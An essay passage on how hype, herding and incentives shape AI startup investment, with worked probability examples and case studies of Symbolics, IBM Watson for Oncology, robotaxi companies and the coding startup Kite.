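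The gain didn't reverse, which makes it harder to dismiss as a few days of excitement, but doesn't show that the new price was right. Investors might have learned about real plans from the new name. *What's in a name.com* (Lee, 2001) compared purely cosmetic name changes with those that came with other strategic moves, and found that investors reacted significantly more strongly to the second group. Investors apparently paid some attention to the substance behind a name change, although Cooper and colleagues' result suggests that a company could gain a great deal even when there was very little substance.

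These studies concern listed shares, which anyone could buy. AI startups mostly raise money from professionals who can inspect the product, so the 74% figure is a poor guide to what an AI label adds to a funding round. Measuring that would require comparing startups that adopted the label with similar ones that did not, and separating the label's effect from the effect of any change in the product. False labels are a further problem, known as AI washing, but even an accurate label can attract investment if investors respond to the category instead of the company.

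### How to tell whether agreement is independent

An investor who hears that ten others have backed a company should ask which of them saw data such as contracts, customer retention figures, or the product running on a customer's own work, and which knew only that others were investing. It also helps to know the order in which they decided, because an investor who committed before knowing who would lead the round provides evidence that a later one may not.

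Investors who saw data may have seen the same data. If two funds relied on one consultant's report or called the same reference customers, they share a single source. Existing investors who put in more money may know the company well, but they also benefit when a new round raises the value of their shares. It helps to ask what they learned since the last round that led them to invest again.

The most useful answer may come from investors who examined the company and declined. Suppose ten investors judge a company independently, and each is right 70% of the time. On average, three will back a bad company and seven will back a good one. Three well-known investors on an announcement are much weaker evidence if seven other funds saw the same figures and declined.

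Goldfarb and Kirsch suggest asking whether people's beliefs come from relevant experience or are guesses, and whether they look to one another for proof that they are right. The same questions apply when ten funds have turned down a company, since the last eight may have declined only because the first two did.

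## Why people keep stating a public thesis

The investors in an information cascade are trying to be right, and they copy others because the others may know something. Real investors also have to raise money, find companies to invest in and keep their jobs. A confident public thesis can help with all three long before anyone knows whether it is correct.

### What a thesis earns

An investor who argues publicly that AI will transform legal work tends to hear from founders of legal AI companies, a supply of opportunities that investors call deal flow. The thesis also gives limited partners a reason to choose this fund over others that promise only good judgement, and it attracts recruits and journalists. Inside a company, a product leader can use a thesis to ask for a budget and a team, and may be promoted for the launch before customers have decided whether they want the product.

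Most of these rewards come soon after the person speaks, whereas a startup may take ten years to succeed or fail. A hedged statement might be more accurate, but a founder choosing between two investors will probably prefer the one who sounds sure that the market will exist.

The management fee is the easiest reward to measure. At the usual 2%, a $1 billion fund pays its manager $20 million a year however the investments turn out. Suppose a fashionable thesis lets a manager raise $1 billion instead of $300 million. The yearly fee rises from $6 million to $20 million, which adds $70 million over a five-year investment period. To earn the same $70 million from carried interest at 20%, the manager would have to make an extra $350 million in profit.

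Managers do have reasons to care about being right. If the $1 billion fund returns $3 billion, they earn $400 million in carry, four times the five years of fees, but they earn no carry if it returns $1 billion or less. At the median contribution of 1.7%, they also have $17 million of their own money in the fund. Poor results make the next fund harder to raise.

But these incentives are weaker than they look. Managers often start raising the next fund before they have sold many companies from the last one, so limited partners have to judge them by paper valuations, which a popular thesis tends to push up. A manager whose fund loses half its money personally loses $8.5 million, after collecting $100 million in fees (though much of that covers salaries and other costs). Carry also gives managers a share of the gains but not of the losses. Managers therefore have some reason to prefer an exciting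 thesis that could pay enormously to one that is more likely to be true.

### Why dissent can look like incompetence

Reputational herding means agreeing with others because dissent makes one look less able. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations can rationally imitate one another and ignore substantial private information. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) explain the model plainly in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, and a simple version needs only a little arithmetic.

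Suppose half of all managers are able, and nobody knows which half, including the managers themselves. Able managers who study the same investment all receive the same signal, good or bad, because they are reading real evidence. The others' signals are coin flips. Two managers decide one after the other, and for now each follows their own signal. The possibilities are:

| Who is able | Probability | They agree | They disagree |
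|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Only the first | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Total | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

An employer who sees the two decisions can now estimate the chance that the second manager is able:

If they agree: (0.25 + 0.125) / 0.625 = 0.60

If they disagree: 0.125 / 0.375 ≈ 0.33

The estimate started at 50%. Because two able managers never disagree, agreement raises the estimate and disagreement lowers it, even before anyone knows how the investment turned out.

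Knowing the outcome doesn't remove the penalty. Suppose the investment was equally likely to be good or bad, and the able managers' signal is right 80% of the time. The chance that the second manager is able is then:

| | Second manager was right | Second manager was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Disagreed with the first | 53% | 13% |

A manager who is wrong along with others loses little reputation, since the same evidence sometimes misleads all the able managers at once, but being wrong alone damages a manager's reputation severely. Even a manager who is right alone looks slightly worse than one who is right along with others, because a disagreement between two managers shows that at least one of them was guessing.

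A second manager whose signal contradicts the first manager's decision therefore has a strong reason to copy that decision. Once employers expect copying, they learn nothing from agreement, and their estimate of the chance that the second manager is skilled stays at 50%. But if they still take dissent as a sign of a contrary signal, dissenting lowers that estimate to 33%. Managers then copy to protect their reputations, and conformity, as Bikhchandani and Sharma put it, "preserves the fog" around their ability. Later managers copy for the same reason, so a long line of decisions may depend on the first manager's signal, which has a 50% chance of being random.

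Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* that this result generally does not require able managers to make the same mistakes, although Scharfstein and Stein had thought it did. If people already think an investment is more likely to be good than bad, they think better of it once the first manager invests. A second manager who declines will then probably look wrong, even if able managers reach their views independently. Without the requirement of shared mistakes, the theory applies more widely.

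The model leaves out some things that would encourage dissent. It assumes that managers care only about their reputations and don't know whether they are skilled. An investor with a long record, or a lot of personal money in the fund, has less to fear from disagreeing. The model also keeps the price of the investment fixed, and Bikhchandani and Sharma say it is unclear how much changing prices would reduce the problem.

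Product leaders at listed companies face a related pressure from shareholders. In a model by Brandenburger and Polak, managers who care about the current share price may do what the stock market favours even when they have better information than the market. A chief executive could announce an AI strategy for this reason while privately thinking the money would be better spent elsewhere.

### What happened to analysts who disagreed

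Some of the best evidence on careers comes from securities analysts, who publish earnings forecasts that researchers can check. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely to lose their jobs for forecasts that departed from the consensus than experienced analysts who were equally accurate. This fits the theory, since employers know less about a newcomer's ability.

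Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up to a more prestigious house. Among equally accurate analysts, optimists (those who often forecast above the consensus) were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Accuracy mattered less from 1996 to 2000 than it had before, and somewhat weaker evidence suggests that optimism mattered more.

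Hong and Kubik mention the well-known case of the investment bank Merrill Lynch. It lost Jonathan Cohen, an analyst who relied on valuation models and would not accept the figures that technology companies' managers provided. It then hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow the managers' projections. After the collapse of the internet shares Blodget had championed, Merrill Lynch gave him the coveted job of covering Microsoft.

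Brokerages earn commissions when people trade and fees when companies sell shares, so they have a particular reason to favor optimists. Venture firms are in a different business, and the 90% figure doesn't apply to them, but they similarly gain when other people want to buy into the companies they have invested in.

### Whether speakers believe what they say

These rewards might lead people to say things they don't believe. They might also change what people believe, and there is experimental evidence of this.

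In a 2019 study, the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele gave 288 people an intelligence test and told half of them that they could earn €15 by persuading others in a short meeting that they had done well. Before the meetings, everyone privately estimated their chance of having scored in the top two of a group of four, under payment rules that made an honest answer the most profitable. Those told about the reward gave an average of 62.0%, and the rest gave 57.8%. The true average has to be 50%, so both groups were overconfident, but the prospect of persuading others increased people's overconfidence.

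That difference was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers removed one unusual participant. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%, so the effect is probably real.

Believing in oneself also helped. The researchers gave participants a hint about their performance that was sometimes wrong, which raised some people's confidence by chance. For each extra percentage point of a participant's private confidence, the people they met rated that participant's chance of being in the top two about a third of a point higher. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people who expected to persuade others overrated their own performance, and that their confidence made them more persuasive. Participants gathered information in a way likely to bring them good news. A founder who calls only enthusiastic customers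 before a pitch might become more confident in the same way.

Laboratory tests are short, and their participants usually have little experience of persuasion. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) therefore studied international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign experienced debaters to one side of a motion, so they cannot choose the side they already believe. The debaters came to think that the facts favoured their side and grew more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in the laboratory, but it persisted after an hour of hearing arguments from both sides and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger.

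A founder may pitch the same thesis for years, far longer than the afternoon a debater spends arguing a side. Repetition could strengthen the effect, or daily contact with customers could weaken it, and these experiments don't show which. They do show that sincerity is poor evidence that a thesis is true, so an investor learns little about a thesis from seeing that the founder believes it.

People might also stick to a position they have taken in public because they want to look consistent. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested a narrow version of this idea, that people want to look consistent to the experimenter, and found no evidence for it. Investors who have put money behind a thesis have more to lose from changing their minds, and there is stronger evidence that they stick to it.

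### Why firms keep funding failing companies

Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad*, examined American venture investments between 1989 and 2004 and interviewed people in the industry. Venture firms became less likely to stop funding a company as they took part in more rounds, although the expected returns fell from round to round. Falling returns alone should have made them more willing to stop. Guler attributes the pattern partly to politics inside the firm and partly to pressure from co-investors and limited partners. Procedures meant to guard against one person's bias, such as requiring colleagues to agree, could make the politics worse.

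Suppose a fund has put $5 million into a failing company, which now asks for $3 million more. The fund's shares are worthless without the new money and have a 10% chance of bringing in $20 million with it. The fund should refuse, because the $5 million is gone either way and the expected return on the new $3 million is only $2 million. But if it refuses, the partner who championed the company has to explain the loss now, whereas another round postpones that and may raise the company's valuation on paper.

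Refusing to reinvest in a company can also hurt the investor. The venture investor Fred Wilson writes in *Sunk Costs*, on the blog AVC, that his firm tries to judge each new investment by the return on the new money alone. But investors who reinvest in only one in ten of their seed companies will get a reputation for it, and may see fewer good companies later. Wilson's firm had reinvested in every one of its seed companies, and a few of those investments were marginal or bad.

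A bad investment in one company can therefore be sensible for the firm. If refusing to pay the $3 million would cost the firm more than $1 million in lost opportunities, it should pay. But the current fund's limited partners bear the loss, while much of the benefit may go to the firm's later funds, in which they may not invest.

The ability to end failing investments seems to matter a great deal. In an earlier dissertation, *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, Guler found that venture firms differed significantly in how well they did this, but not in how well they managed successful investments. Firms that stopped at the right time did better in the long run. Firms with more experience, and those with fewer spare resources, were better at stopping. The link between stopping well and performance is a correlation, and good firms may just receive clearer information about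 their companies.

Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev also argue that managers delay giving up on bad projects until an industry-wide shock forces some good ones to close too, letting the managers "blend in with the crowd." If this is common, many of the companies that investors write off in a crash had already failed, and the crash only made the failure easier to admit.

### Why a famous correct call is weak evidence

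People often defend a bold thesis by pointing out that the speaker was right about the last big thing. Management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement.

Suppose 100 forecasters consider a startup that later becomes a huge success. Eighty are careful and predict only one in twenty of the startups that become huge successes. The other twenty are reckless and predict huge success for half of all startups, good or bad. Four careful forecasters and ten reckless ones will have predicted this startup's success. The reckless are a fifth of all the forecasters but more than two thirds of those who can now claim to have predicted it.

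Denrell and Fang checked this against economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation collected by the Wall Street Journal. The forecaster with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst overall record. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that this person's forecasts missed by 41.5%, against an average of 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after a California jeans maker could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

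The investing blog Daily Speculations fairly objects that the data cover only three years, from 2002 to 2005. It also objects that the test is close to circular. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, and anyone who makes many such forecasts will tend to have large errors. This objection is less damaging, because they argue that frequent extreme forecasts produce both the famous successes and the large errors.

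Clement and Tse (2005), however, found that securities analysts' bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than those that stayed close to the consensus, and that analysts with better records were more likely to be bold. This result is compatible with the earlier one if some people depart from the consensus because they know something and others do so by habit, but one correct call is not enough to tell which kind of person made it.

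A poor average record also doesn't prove that someone is a poor venture investor, since one large success can make up for many failures. To judge them, we need to know every investment they made, including those they no longer mention, and what each cost. We need a full record for doubters too, because someone who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right and may become famous for it.

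### Where optimism becomes a false statement

Founders have to be optimistic in public because they are asking people to pay for something that does not exist yet, even though most founders know that companies like theirs usually fail. A founder who says "we expect our software to build apps without engineers within three years" is making a forecast, which investors can discount. Saying that the software does this today is a factual claim, and it is a lie if the founder knows it is false, however likely it is to become true later. A forecast is also dishonest if the founder privately expects something else, but that is much harder to prove, especially when the founder may have come to believe it.

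AI washing means falsely claiming or exaggerating a product's use of AI to attract money or customers. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its first such cases, against two investment advisers. It found that Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in its AI, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The two firms paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors brought a more serious case against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors were completing them by hand.

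Builder.ai, a London company, offered to build apps with the help of AI. In 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that human engineers did much of the work that the company, then called Engineer.ai, attributed to AI. The company raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, most of it after that report, so investors had a public reason to ask how much of the work the software did. It entered insolvency in 2025.

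Negi (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Builder.ai*, says the company collapsed under the weight of its own hype. Hype may explain why people wanted to believe in Builder.ai, but press reports in 2025 also said the company had cut its 2024 sales figure from $220 million to about $55 million. A wrong figure for past sales is a different problem from excessive hope about AI. An investor who doubted everything the company said about the future of software could still have lost money by trusting its accounts.

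### How to discount a thesis by the speaker's stake

The first step is to write down what the speaker gains if people believe the thesis now, what they lose if it proves wrong, and when they would lose it. A manager raising a fund gains fees immediately and may lose their reputation in ten years. A paying customer who gets nothing for recommending the product has much less at stake. Doubters have stakes too. A short seller profits if the share price falls, an established company may want customers to wait, and a commentator may have built an audience on scepticism.

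The next step is to ask how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose an investor thinks a thesis has a 30% chance of being right, and then hears it from a fund manager who has already bet on it. Such a manager might state it publicly 95% of the time if it is right and 90% of the time if it is wrong. The chance that it is right becomes

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.31

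The fund manager's statement hardly changes the chance that the thesis is right. If someone without a stake would endorse the thesis 60% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, the same calculation puts that chance at 56% after they endorse it. If the fund manager publicly abandons the thesis, the chance falls to about 18%, because people rarely say things that cost them money unless they have a reason. These percentages are guesses, but even rough guesses are enough to tell whose statements deserve attention.

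It then helps to separate the speaker's forecasts from the factual claims offered to support them. Claims about sales, contracts and how much work the software does are true or false no matter who makes them, and an investor can ask for proof. The best way to test the forecasts is to ask what the speaker predicted before and how all of those predictions turned out. People who keep a private record of their forecasts can answer this properly.

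A claim can still be true when the person making it has a motive to promote it. The fund manager in the example had a strong incentive to promote the thesis, yet the estimate ended at 31%, slightly above where it began. Discounting a statement means going back to what one would have thought without it. Concluding that a thesis is false because its author profits from it is a separate mistake, and could cause an investor to miss a good company.

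## AI ventures that misjudged what the technology could do

An AI venture can fail because its thesis was false, because the thesis was true but too early, or because the thesis was true but the company could not carry it out. People often conclude that the thesis was false. An investor who hears the same idea from another founder needs to know which happened.

If a competitor makes the idea work at about the same time, the failed company was probably the problem. If the idea works years later, after something specific has changed, such as the price of computing, the timing was wrong. An idea that keeps failing despite better technology, enough money and different managers is probably false. A thesis can also be too broad to be useful. "Computers will help doctors treat cancer" was almost certain to come true eventually, but a hospital could not use it to decide whether to buy a particular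 product.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

An expert system applies a specialist's knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules. In the early 1980s, many researchers and executives thought such systems would spread through business. Symbolics, founded in 1980 by people from MIT's AI laboratory, also bet that AI programmers would want an expensive computer designed for Lisp, the language in which they wrote most of these systems.

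*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) reports that Symbolics received more than $70 million in venture funding. Investors put $40 million into a rival, Lisp Machines Inc., which had sales of $10 million in 1984. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded many of the customers. Forecasts published in 1986 for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Actual revenue was around $400 million, about a fifth of the lowest forecast.

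The most widely cited success was XCON, originally called R1, which worked out the components for each computer customers ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC had tried to write a conventional program for the job and failed. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

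XCON was good evidence that an expert system could be very valuable to one company, but there was much less evidence about other companies. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion at a large AI conference in 1984. Someone in the audience asked for examples of successful expert systems other than XCON, adding, "I don't see any." John McDermott, who had created XCON, named several, but did not know how regularly companies used them or how much the systems saved. Another panelist, Roger Schank, warned that big companies were staffing AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, and would turn against AI when those groups disappointed them. The chair, Drew McDermott, raised the possibility of an "AI Winter" but thought it unlikely.

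XCON itself was expensive to maintain because DEC had to keep changing the rules as its products changed. Soloway et al. (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, which is about twelve every working day. The system still performed well, but it was becoming harder to modify, and DEC developed a new language for writing its successor.

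If each change took one person half a day, the work would occupy about seven people, who might cost $700,000 a year. DEC could easily afford that to save $25 million. A company with equally complicated products but a fiftieth of DEC's savings would spend $700,000 to save $500,000. Maintenance costs depend on how many rules there are and how often they change, while the savings depend on how often the company uses them. XCON's success was therefore poor evidence that a smaller company should build something similar.

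Phillips gives another reason why few expert systems from the 1980s came into regular use. An expert system usually needed data from a company's other software, but corporate programmers seldom knew Lisp and had trouble connecting the two. Suppliers that used standard languages from the start, or switched early, did better than those that delayed, so some of the failures came from the choices of particular companies.

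Lisp machines had a more basic problem, which was that ordinary computers were improving quickly. Phillips describes the usual rule of thumb, that general-purpose chips double in speed every eighteen months. If a specialised machine starts out *k* times as fast as an ordinary one and does not improve, its lead lasts

1.5 × log₂(*k*) years

If competitors double their speed every 18 months, a machine that starts out five times as fast loses its lead in about three and a half years without improvements. If its maker can double its speed every two years, the lead lasts almost fourteen years. An investor in Symbolics therefore needed to know whether a small company could improve its chips nearly as fast as much larger companies could. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, but it still cost about twice as much as a competing workstation from Sun Microsystems.

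Weinreb, one of Symbolics' founders, wrote in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that the company was slow to admit that its lead was disappearing. Colleagues thought that employees who questioned the value of special hardware "just didn't get it." This resembles the penalty for dissent in models of reputational herding, except that it came from colleagues instead of an employer. Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988, according to Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues in *Symbolics, Inc*. Withington, a Symbolics employee, defended the Lisp machine in *The Lisp Machine* (1991) and called rumours of its death "greatly exaggerated." Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

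Some expert systems outlasted the boom. *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (Gill, Management Information Systems Quarterly, 1995) surveyed commercial systems from a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, but about a third were thriving. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 in use, although companies are more likely to publish their successes. The technology worked for a limited set of problems, but the forecast that it would work for business in general was wrong.

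The thesis behind Lisp machines was false, at least for a company of Symbolics' size, and better technology made it less true every year. Special hardware doesn't always lose, though. Nvidia sells enough of its specialised AI chips to pay for rapid improvement.

An outsider in 1985 could have worked out how long the hardware's lead might last and asked for a second example like XCON. The maintenance problem was harder to see before companies had run large systems for several years. But some technical limits were public. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, wrote that systems which reasoned from basic principles were usually too slow for large practical problems, and that only researchers used them. This gave buyers reason to doubt that a program could reason its way through unfamiliar situations.

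### IBM Watson in cancer care

IBM's Watson computer became famous in 2011 for beating two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM believed that a machine able to process medical literature and patient records could recommend cancer treatments, and perhaps find new ones. It expected health care to be a $200 billion market and had 7,000 people in Watson Health by 2017, according to STAT's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. It also bought several health data companies, including Merge Healthcare and Truven Health Analytics for a combined $3.6 billion.

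One of the first customers was MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which began working with IBM in 2012 on a system called the Oncology Expert Advisor. The hospital spent $62.1 million, much of it on outside consultants, and shelved the project in late 2016. The hospital had never put the system into use or updated it to work with the hospital's new patient record system, according to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*.

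Some of this was bad management. An audit found that the hospital had skirted its university's purchasing rules (*Audit*, The Cancer Letter, 2017). But the project's leader, Lynda Chin, told STAT about technical problems that better purchasing would not have solved. Teaching Watson to read doctors' notes was much harder than expected because they contain abbreviations, mistakes and personal shorthand. Even then, the team could not get records from enough patients at enough hospitals to learn which treatments worked best for which people. Chin said that even 10,000 people with lung cancer was not very many, presumably because researchers would have to divide them into many smaller groups.

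IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Many customers misunderstood how it worked. A nurse in Florida, for example, told STAT that its advice was "really worldwide." The system searched the literature for supporting articles, but its recommendations came from the New York doctors who trained it.

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reported that one or two doctors trained the system on each type of cancer, using hypothetical patients. They used 635 such cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer. The hospital defended this choice, saying that older records would not reflect the latest treatments. That is a reasonable concern, but a system trained on hypothetical patients can learn only what its trainers would prescribe and not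 whether the treatment would work.

Internal documents from the summer of 2017 described several unsafe recommendations by Watson. In one, it recommended a drug combination including bevacizumab for a man with severe bleeding, although bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the case was a test, not a real patient, and the documents did not mention harm to anyone.

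The published evidence consisted mostly of studies that compared Watson's recommendations with doctors' choices. Agreement reached 96% for some cancers in some countries, but agreement doesn't show whether a system improves treatment. If doctors choose the best treatment for 70 out of 100 patients, a system that always makes the same choices has 100% agreement with them and improves nobody's treatment. A system that chooses the best treatment for all 100 has only 70% agreement. Low agreement could also come from a system that chooses worse treatments than the doctors do. Finding out whether a system helps requires measuring what happens to patients, or at least how doctors' decisions change.

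IBM knew about this weakness. In one of the internal presentations, Andrew Norden, IBM's deputy health chief, said that the studies' design made negative findings "unlikely" and that a rigorous study might embarrass the company. Soon after leaving IBM, Norden told STAT that a clinical trial before sales began had been unnecessary, and compared the idea to a randomised trial of parachutes.

Outsiders had reason to be suspicious even without the internal documents. IBM was selling the system although nobody had published an independent study of whether it helped. A Danish hospital ran its own comparison, found that Watson agreed with its doctors only about 33% of the time, and decided not to buy. IBM had no evidence that Watson was right, although the low score alone did not prove it wrong. Other hospitals relied on IBM's reputation. By 2018, 230 of them were using the product, but that number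 was poor evidence that it worked. A doctor at one of them told IBM, "We bought it for marketing."

In 2022 IBM sold much of Watson Health's data and analytics business to the private equity firm Francisco Partners. It did not disclose the price, which press reports put at more than $1 billion.

IBM described Watson for Oncology as a system that drew new insights from data. That was false, and more time would not have made it true, because the product did not learn from patients' results. The broader idea of using computers to choose cancer treatments is more promising. Language models have since become much better at reading messy notes, which removes part of Chin's first problem, but they don't by themselves give a hospital access to other hospitals' records or show which treatment works better. A founder with a similar product today should have to explain where the evidence for its treatment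 choices will come from.

### Driverless cars

In the late 2010s, car and technology companies predicted when cars would drive themselves. In 2016 Ford announced that it intended to have a fully autonomous vehicle in high-volume commercial operation by 2021. General Motors (GM) said in 2017 that it planned to launch a large robotaxi service in 2019. In March 2018 Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, announced that it would add up to 20,000 Jaguars to its fleet in their first two years of production, enough for about a million trips a day.

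Carmakers then invested billions of dollars. Ford committed $1 billion to the startup Argo AI in 2017, and Volkswagen later agreed to contribute cash and one of its own businesses, together worth $2.6 billion. GM bought another startup, Cruise, in 2016 and eventually spent more than $10 billion on it.

Companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report how often a human driver took over, and these reports gave real evidence of progress. For 2018, Waymo reported about one takeover per 11,000 miles and Cruise about one per 5,200. The figures were hard to compare because each company chose its own routes and had some discretion over which takeovers to count. They were also a poor measure of the risk of serious accidents, which are much rarer than takeovers.

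Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how much driving it would take to show that autonomous cars killed fewer people than human drivers did. Americans had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about *e*^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the fleet is safer than human drivers after a perfect record, we need that chance to be no more than 5% at the human rate:

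*n* = ln(20) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to show whether they caused fewer deaths than human drivers. Road testing alone was therefore unlikely to answer that question by 2021. This did not mean that Ford or GM would miss its date, because companies could open a service without this proof.

The promised dates passed, and in October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo, which closed. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable autonomous vehicles on a large scale were "a long way off" and that Ford would not necessarily have to develop the technology itself.

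Cruise did carry passengers without a driver. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In December 2024 GM ended its funding for the robotaxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service.

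Waymo was running driverless taxis in the same city when Cruise lost its permits, and it kept operating. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week. This is roughly 71,000 a day, or about 7% of the million daily trips it had talked about in 2018. Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles of driving.

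In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, though it said nobody had been injured. By November 2026 it had also paused its freeway rides. A car that drives well on most days can still mishandle an unusual situation, so driverless cars work on some roads before they work on others.

The idea of driverless taxis was sound, but the companies got the dates wrong. Waymo could operate in the same city as Cruise with broadly similar technology, so Cruise also had problems of its own. Argo is harder to classify because its owners stopped funding it before it had a large commercial service, and we don't know whether more time would have been enough. Waymo had the advantage of a very rich parent company that kept funding it for many years, and we can't tell from its number of rides whether that spending will earn a good return.

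An outsider in 2018 had reason to doubt the robotaxi companies' launch dates, because the companies were promising services across whole cities while most of their cars still carried safety drivers. It would have been much harder to tell which company would last. Waymo's reported figures were better than Cruise's, but the comparison was unreliable, and no outsider could have predicted the accident in San Francisco. An investor who took Argo's closure as proof that robotaxis would never work would have made a worse mistake than one who only doubted the dates.

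### Kite and AI coding

Adam Smith founded Kite in 2014 on the idea that AI could help programmers by completing their code as they typed. Investors provided tens of millions of dollars. Kite attracted 500,000 users, but too few would pay for it, and the company closed in November 2022. In a farewell message, which appears in GenAI Works' *Kite*, Smith said the company had been "10+ years too early."

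Smith's explanation was mostly technical. Kite needed to offer programmers a tenfold improvement to break through, and its models fell well short. The best models of the time did not capture the structure of code, including how a line might depend on a distant part of the program. Smith estimated that building better ones would cost about $100 million, according to Analytics Drift. Kite's software also ran on users' own computers, as DevClass' *Kite AI coding pulled down to earth* notes, which limited the size of its models.

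If we count from Kite's founding, ten years too early means the technology would be ready in 2024 or later, which was a good estimate. AI coding tools grew rapidly over the next few years. Anysphere, the company behind the code editor Cursor, said in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. Lazzaro (2026) reports in *How cutting out product management enabled Kilo to compete* that the market was moving so quickly that in January 2026 another startup, Kilo, launched a subscription plan three days after thinking of it.

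The month after Kite closed, *With Kite’s demise, can generative AI for code succeed?* said that the failure did not "bode well" for other companies trying to sell AI coding tools. Its most prominent example of such a tool was GitHub's Copilot, which Smith thought was promising but still far from good enough.

There was already evidence against this view. GitHub, a competitor with a much larger model, had begun charging $10 a month for Copilot in June 2022, which tested whether programmers would pay. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) had tested the kind of model behind Copilot on 164 short programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, solved none of them, and its Codex model solved 28.8%. Codex was still far from matching a professional programmer, but this was a large improvement in about a year.

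The timing explains why Kite struggled in its early years, but it explains less by 2021, when GitHub and OpenAI had a better product and the money to improve it. DevClass reports that Kite had described its software as "temporarily unavailable" since at least June 2021. Kite was also the wrong company to take the next step, because it had raised much less than Smith thought that step would cost.

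An outsider could have seen in 2019 that code completion was not yet good enough to justify much spending. It was hard to predict that much larger models would change this within a few years, and even people who had worked on the problem for eight years misjudged how close that change was. But by late 2022, an investor could have noticed that Kite's failure was weak evidence about models Kite could never afford.

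### When "too early" is a useful explanation

Founders prefer to say that they were too early, because it makes a failure sound like foresight. The claim is meaningful only if they can name what was missing. Kite lacked capable models, and AI coding businesses grew once those models existed. Chips became much faster while Symbolics was still operating, but they helped its competitors, so a Lisp machine company could not have succeeded by waiting.

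Being early is costly because the money may run out first. If there is a 10% chance each year that the missing technology arrives, the chance that it arrives within *n* years is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

In a hypothetical case, a company with enough money for four years has a 34% chance of lasting until the technology it needs arrives, and enough money for eight years raises that chance to 57%. The company must still be able to use the technology when it comes. A competitor can wait and start then, without having paid for the earlier years.

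An early company therefore needs to build something that will still be valuable later. Waymo accumulated driving experience and permission to operate. Kite had half a million users, but a rival with a better model could win them over. XCON did not have to wait, because the available technology could already solve one of DEC's problems well enough to pay for itself.

Investors who turn down a venture because the technology is not ready should write down what would change their minds, and check once or twice a year whether it has happened. For example, they might wait for a model that can solve half of a specified set of tasks at a price customers already pay. Otherwise they may remember only that the idea failed and miss the company that later makes it work.

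## AI ventures that misjudged customers and competitors

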